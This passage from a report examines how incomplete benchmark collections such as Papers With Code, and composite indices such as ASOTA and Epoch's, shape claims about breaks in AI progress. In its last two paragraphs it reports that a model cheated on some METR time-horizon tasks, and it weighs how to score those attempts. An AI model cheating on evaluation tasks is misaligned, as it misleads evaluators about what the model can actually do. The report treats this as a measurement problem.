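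HyperAI lists monoT5 at an AP of 0.3876. That is 28% above the tuned RM3 but only 5% above the merged runs of 2009, which scored 0.3686, so the record rose less than the comparison with RM3 suggests. An earlier transformer may already have passed 0.3686, but most transformer results on the list have no AP, only a measure based on the top 20 documents.

The size of this step, measured in years of earlier progress, depends almost entirely on how one treats the flat decade. The record rose by 0.002 a year from 2004 to 2009. At that rate, the 0.019 gained by 2020 equals 9.5 years of progress but took eleven years, so the size is −1.5 years. If the trend instead runs from 2004 to 2019, the rate is about 0.0007 a year and the size is 27.5 years, well past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The second figure seems fairer because researchers had been trying throughout the flat years, but it applies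 to a break in 2020.

A rule against extra training data would remove the step altogether. HyperAI marks monoT5's result as "zero-shot", meaning that the model learned to rank from other data, without training on Robust04's relevance judgments. The rule might also remove the best title-only run of 2004, because some of the Queens College runs added words from the web to the query.

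## Papers With Code and other collections: what incomplete records do to a trend

Yang and colleagues examined 130 papers to trace the record on Robust04, a single test collection. Nobody can do that for thousands of benchmarks, so claims about the pace of AI as a whole usually rest on collections that other people compiled. The largest was Papers With Code, which held perhaps a third of the record-setting results on the benchmarks it covered and relatively few from before 2013. In a collection like that, a break in the trend in 2012 can disappear, move to another year or look larger than it was.

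### Two collections from 2017

The blogger who called the 2011 speech result a discontinuity was surveying progress in games, images, speech, translation and other language tasks. The blogger found that deep learning had brought jumps in image and speech recognition but not in language processing, and tentatively suggested that this was because deep learning works best on sensory data such as pictures and sound.

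The evidence on language came from three tasks for which a wiki had kept scores. On analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, accuracy had risen steadily, and no system on the list used deep learning. The best system for recognising paraphrases didn't use it either. Only the third task, picking the sentence that answers a question, allowed a comparison between deep learning and earlier methods. The neural networks that appeared in 2014 brought no sudden improvement over the best systems of 2013.

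That is weak evidence for a contrast between language and the senses. The survey had no series for the Penn Treebank, where the single-model record improved sharply in 2014. If the blogger had picked that benchmark, language would have shown a jump too. The survey also reported that the MNIST error rate took five years to halve and then 20 years to halve again. The second halving, from 0.40% to about 0.21%, actually took ten years, from 2003 to 2013.

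The other collection came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon raise legal, political and safety questions, and it had found no good single source for the state of the art. Eckersley and Nasser built the collection as a public notebook that anyone could edit. They drew on eight earlier collections, including the blog survey, Benenson's image tables and lists of speech and chess results, and turned to research papers where these collections had gaps.

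A merged collection also contains results admitted under different rules, and the notebook handles some of these differences well. It plots separate curves for a reading test with 1,000 and with 10,000 training examples per task, since the amount of training data can affect results as much as it did on Switchboard. It also separates the 2014 and 2015 translation test sets. For the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest with new questions every year, Eckersley and Nasser suggest also putting each year's questions to the most successful earlier entrants.

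Dates were harder. Eckersley and Nasser had not carefully checked which version of a preprint first reported each of their early scores, so they marked the dates they had checked by linking to a numbered version of the preprint. An entry without a version number still needs checking. The version matters for papers like R-CNN, whose best-known scores came in a revision. Work on the notebook stopped after 2017, so any dates that were wrong then are probably still wrong.

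### Papers With Code and what is left of it

Papers With Code had a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric, with links to the papers and, where possible, their code. According to Codesota's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. The web address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the leaderboards are gone.

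The last public snapshot of Papers With Code is on GitHub, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026), as files that list papers, methods, datasets and evaluation results. Codesota runs competing leaderboards and so has an interest in describing the old site as dead, but Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, also calls it unmaintained. Researchers who use the frozen archive will at least start from the same results. Earlier studies did not, because Ott and colleagues used an export from July 2022 and Douglas and Verstyuk retrieved theirs in November 2024.

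Niels has been building a replacement. AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, and he verifies the results himself. So far he has included only prominent papers that he already knew to be state of the art. This is a sensible way to start a leaderboard, but a historical frontier built from it would be missing any record he overlooked. Nor could anyone recompute the curve under a stricter rule that excluded some of his entries, because the results that would then hold the record were never entered.

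Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who argued for paying attention to results below the frontier, studied 25 of the site's best-covered benchmarks, with an average of about 80 results each. They found that groups spanning several institutions, and groups that kept returning to a benchmark, were more likely to improve its record. They warned that these findings do not extend beyond the popular benchmarks they chose, and most benchmarks on the site have far fewer results. Douglas and Verstyuk counted 8,858 usable combinations of task and dataset, of which only 1,106, or 12%, had ten or more results.

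### Half the benchmarks have too few dates

Ott and colleagues started with 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 from computer vision and 1,318 from language processing. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from at least three different dates. Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress requires at least three results, two to establish the earlier rate and one for the jump. When they sorted record curves by shape, they required five entries spread over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the original set.

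An earlier version of their study covered 1,688 benchmarks, and The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks* reports that 66% of those had more than three results from different times. That is a lower share of well-documented benchmarks than in the smaller selection, even though the threshold for counting as well documented seems slightly lower. Researchers may have used the remaining third many times without anyone adding their results to the site, so The Decoder's conclusion that these benchmarks were unused "and therefore useless" doesn't follow.

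A program has to know whether a score is an accuracy or an error rate before it can pick the best one. If it gets this wrong, it will treat the worst results as records. Ott and colleagues found 662 metrics that contributors had used consistently and 87 that they had apparently used in both senses. The researchers settled the conflicting cases by hand.

In both vision and language, the number of benchmarks with results began to rise in 2013 and grew faster in 2017 and 2018. By 2020 there were 1,100 active benchmarks in vision and 432 in language. Ott and colleagues connect the early start in image classification to deep learning, which first excelled there. This is plausible, and AlexNet's success surely drew people to the subject. But the study counts a benchmark as new in the year of its first recorded result. If contributors to a site that developed after 2012 entered mostly recent papers,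 many older benchmarks would appear to date from 2013 or later.

Anyone who counts the records set each year in this collection will therefore find a surge shortly after 2012, whether or not systems were improving faster. Dividing by the number of active benchmarks helps, and Ott and colleagues plot both numbers. But the division doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a growing collection has many young benchmarks, which tend to have easy gains left.

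### How many records are missing

Ott and colleagues also estimated how much the site had missed. They drew ten vision datasets and ten language datasets at random. The papers that introduced these datasets, together with all the papers citing them, came to 7,595. They then read a random sample of 365 citing papers and found 14 that reported a new record. The calculation goes as follows:

- 14/365 = 3.84% of the sampled papers set a record.
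- 3.84% of 7,595 is about 291 papers.
- Papers With Code had records from 95 papers, and 95/291 = 33%.

The site held about a third of the record-setting papers. The researchers considered that enough for studying benchmarks in aggregate, which is reasonable, but a third is not much evidence for the history of any one benchmark.

The estimate is also quite uncertain, because it depends on only 14 papers. They chose the sample size to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but that margin applies to shares near 50%. For a share as small as 3.84% it would be useless, since it is larger than the share itself. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, suits small shares better. With p = 14/365, n = 365 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

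[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

This gives a range of 2.3% to 6.3%. The number of record-setting papers could then be between about 175 and 481, and the site's coverage between 20% and 54%. It is fairer to describe that coverage as "between a fifth and a half" than as "a third".

It is also unclear whether the 14 include papers already on the site. Ott and colleagues say they looked for records that the site did not already have, but they calculate coverage as if the 14 were all the records in the sample. If the 14 were only the missing ones, adding the 95 papers on the site to the 291 gives a total of 386, and coverage falls to 25%, with a range of 16% to 35%.

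A third difficulty biases the estimate in the opposite direction. They decided whether a result had been a record by comparing it with the scores on the site. If the site was missing the true record at the time, a paper could beat the best listed score but fall short of the best published one. Some of the 14 may therefore not have been records, in which case the site's coverage was better than the estimate suggests.

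None of this shows how coverage changed over time, which matters most when looking for a break in the trend. If the site had missed two thirds of the records in every year, the curves would be rough, but the gaps would not favour one period over another. Ott and colleagues cite another analysis that found good coverage overall. It found that the missing papers were mostly little cited, but also that coverage was somewhat biased towards recent work. Such a bias leaves the years before 2012 with the worst coverage.

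### The ImageNet record with results removed

An incomplete collection has the same effect as a strict admission rule, except that nobody chose the rule. If the collection falls further short of the complete record before the break than after it, the break looks too big. If the collection has no results from before the break, there is no drop to measure.

The ImageNet winners from 2010 to 2014 show how much one or two missing results can change a trend. With only the supplied data, the winners had error rates of 28.2%, 25.8%, 16.4%, 11.7% and 6.7%. The table shows what happens when some of these results are missing and no others fill the gap. The share is the largest step divided by the total improvement in the record, as in Ott and colleagues' measure. The last two columns give the size of that step in years, at the rate of improvement from 2010 to 2011.

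| Missing winners | Largest step | Points | Share of total | Size, raw | Size, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2012 | 9.4 | 44% | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 2010 | 2012 | 9.4 | 49% | unknown | unknown |
| 2011 | 2012 | 11.8 | 55% | unknown | unknown |
| 2010 and 2011 | 2014 | 5.0 | 52% | unknown | unknown |
| 2012 | 2013 | 14.1 | 66% | 3.9 | 6.9 |

If a collection is missing the first two winners, its series starts with AlexNet and the 2012 break disappears. Progress from then on looks steady, at about 5 points a year. If only AlexNet is missing, the break moves to 2013 and grows to 12.2 years on the reciprocal scale, above the ten-year threshold that the AlexNet break didn't reach. The 2012 runner-up couldn't have taken AlexNet's place in the series, because its 26.2% error rate was worse than the 2011 record.

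If a collection had a one in three chance of including each winner, independently of the others, it would have a 1 in 27 chance of including all three from 2010 to 2012. One third is too low for ImageNet, which is among the most famous benchmarks in the field, but it may be about right, or even too high, for obscure ones. Attention is concentrated on a few benchmarks. Ott and colleagues found that the most popular 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95% combined.

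When a collection is missing a record, results below the frontier can reduce the effect on the trend. If a collection of reviewed CIFAR-10 results lacks the 9.5% error rate that set the record in December 2012, the AlexNet paper's 11% becomes the record, and the year's drop is 7.5 points instead of 9. The difference is small because two good papers came out in the same month. A benchmark has fewer papers in its early years, so a missing record is less likely to have a close substitute.

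Real series from Papers With Code do start too late. The ImageNet series that Douglas and Verstyuk took from the site begins in 2015, so they also used the competition's results, which go back to 2010. They list no supplement for their Penn Treebank series, which begins in 2014. That series therefore misses the earlier jump for combined models. It also misses the 2014 jump for single models, because that jump led to the first value in the series and there is no earlier value to compare it with.

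### An index of every benchmark

One response to short and patchy records is to pool them. Douglas and Verstyuk combined everything on Papers With Code into an Aggregate State of the Art Index (ASOTA), much as a stock index combines share prices. Its unit is a task paired with a dataset, such as image classification on CIFAR-10, and they update the index daily in four steps.

The first step turns each new record into a relative gain. If a pair's old record is X* and the new one is X, the gain is

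Z = X/X* − 1 for accuracies, and Z = 1 − X/X* for errors.

The second step averages the day's gains, weighting each pair by n, the number of results it has had so far. A gain on a busy benchmark therefore counts for more than one on a benchmark that few people use:

Z̄ = Σ nᵢZᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

The third step multiplies this average by m/B, where m is the number of pairs that improved that day and B is the number of pairs that joined the collection in the past year. They call this version "renewing" because benchmarks stop slowing the index's growth a year after they join. The result is Δ, and the index grows by a factor of 1 + Δ. Finally, they take the logarithm and set the scale so that the index equals 1 in 2009.

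Suppose two pairs improve on the same day. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84% on a benchmark with 30 results, a gain of 5%, and the error rate falls from 10% to 8% on a benchmark with 10 results, a gain of 20%. Weighted by the number of results, the average gain is (30 × 5% + 10 × 20%)/40 = 8.75%. The index rises by 8.75% × 2/100 = 0.175% if 100 pairs joined in the past year, but by 1.75% if only 10 did.

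That tenfold difference has nothing to do with the two improvements. Over a year, the logarithm grows by roughly the average gain times M/B, where M is the number of improvements that year, as long as B stays fairly steady. If one year brings 60 improvements of 5% and 40 new pairs, the index grows by about 7.5%. If the next year also brings 60 improvements of 5% but only 20 new pairs, the index grows by about 15%. Progress appears to have doubled because people introduced fewer benchmarks, or because contributors entered fewer of them.

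This could matter for recent years as well as early ones. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the index has lately grown faster than before. Ott and colleagues found that fewer new language benchmarks appeared in 2020, after a boom in 2018 and 2019. Such a slowdown raises M/B if researchers keep improving the old records. It is hard to guess how much of the index's acceleration comes from this without recomputing the index.

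A breakthrough's weight in the index also depends on whether the person who entered it on the site recorded accuracy or error. The first step, AlexNet, lowered the ImageNet record from 25.8% error to 16.4%, a gain of 36%. Written as accuracy, the same result is a rise from 74.2% to 83.6%, a gain of 13%.

### Too few pairs before 2012

ASOTA's main weakness as evidence on a 2012 break is that it has so little data to average in the early years. The data begin in 1998, the first improvement to a record comes in 2004, and the collection reaches 50 pairs only in 2009. Douglas and Verstyuk sensibly start their scale in 2009, but this leaves three yearly changes up to 2012. A 20% gain on a single benchmark raises the index by 2% in a year when 10 pairs are added, but by 0.02% when 1,000 are added.

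Their notes on ten of the index's increments show that an increment can come from very few benchmarks. Two of the ten come from a single pair each, one for parsing sentences and one for judging video quality. The others come from between 3 and 43 pairs. For three of these, the example given is an Atari video game. Each game is a separate pair, so one paper that tests a new method on dozens of games can set dozens of records in a day.

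The index is therefore weak evidence for or against a break in 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk describe long-run growth in AI as exponential at roughly constant rates, and ASOTA doubles about every two and a half to three years. But deep networks reached Switchboard in 2011, ImageNet in 2012 and PASCAL VOC detection in late 2013. Pooling these three sharp steps with hundreds of unrelated benchmarks could easily make them look like steady growth.

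They also report that AI patents, which double every ten years over the long run, have grown about as fast as ASOTA since 2012. Patent counts don't depend on what anyone uploaded to Papers With Code, so this suggests that something changed around then. However, patent counts measure how much work people do and how keen companies are to protect it, so they are weak evidence of whether the best systems were improving faster.

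Douglas and Verstyuk define six versions of the index, which combine equal or activity-based weights with three ways of treating new pairs, and they prefer the one described above. Plotting all six around 2012 would be a form of multiverse analysis that takes little work. A better test would keep only the pairs with at least two records from before 2012 and track them through the following years. The set of pairs would stay fixed, so a change in the collection could not look like a change in progress. Few pairs would qualify, and most would probably be well-known image and language benchmarks.

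### The same choices in current records

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with the turnover of benchmarks in another way. Its Capabilities Index uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues estimate a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, all on one scale. The expected score is

σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other models link their tests. Adding a benchmark therefore doesn't automatically slow the index, as it does with ASOTA.

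Epoch says that the frontier of this index sped up in April 2024, which this report calls a slope change. The claim holds on the scale defined by the S-shaped curve, and a straight line on that scale would bend if plotted as raw accuracy. A compiler also has to choose which models to include and what date to give each one. A company may finish a model months before releasing it. If that delay shrinks, a frontier dated by release will speed up for a while even though the underlying work has not.

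A newer question for admission rules is how to treat cheating. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ in how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR does not consider any of them robust.

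The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. On a curve that doubled every six months, changing only the scoring rule would move this model by over two years. More than one rule is reasonable. Counting a cheated task as a success overstates what the model can do, because the model did not complete the task. Counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do, because a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task without one. Dropping such attempts avoids both assumptions, but the remaining tasks may be unrepresentative, especially if the model cheats more often on hard ones.
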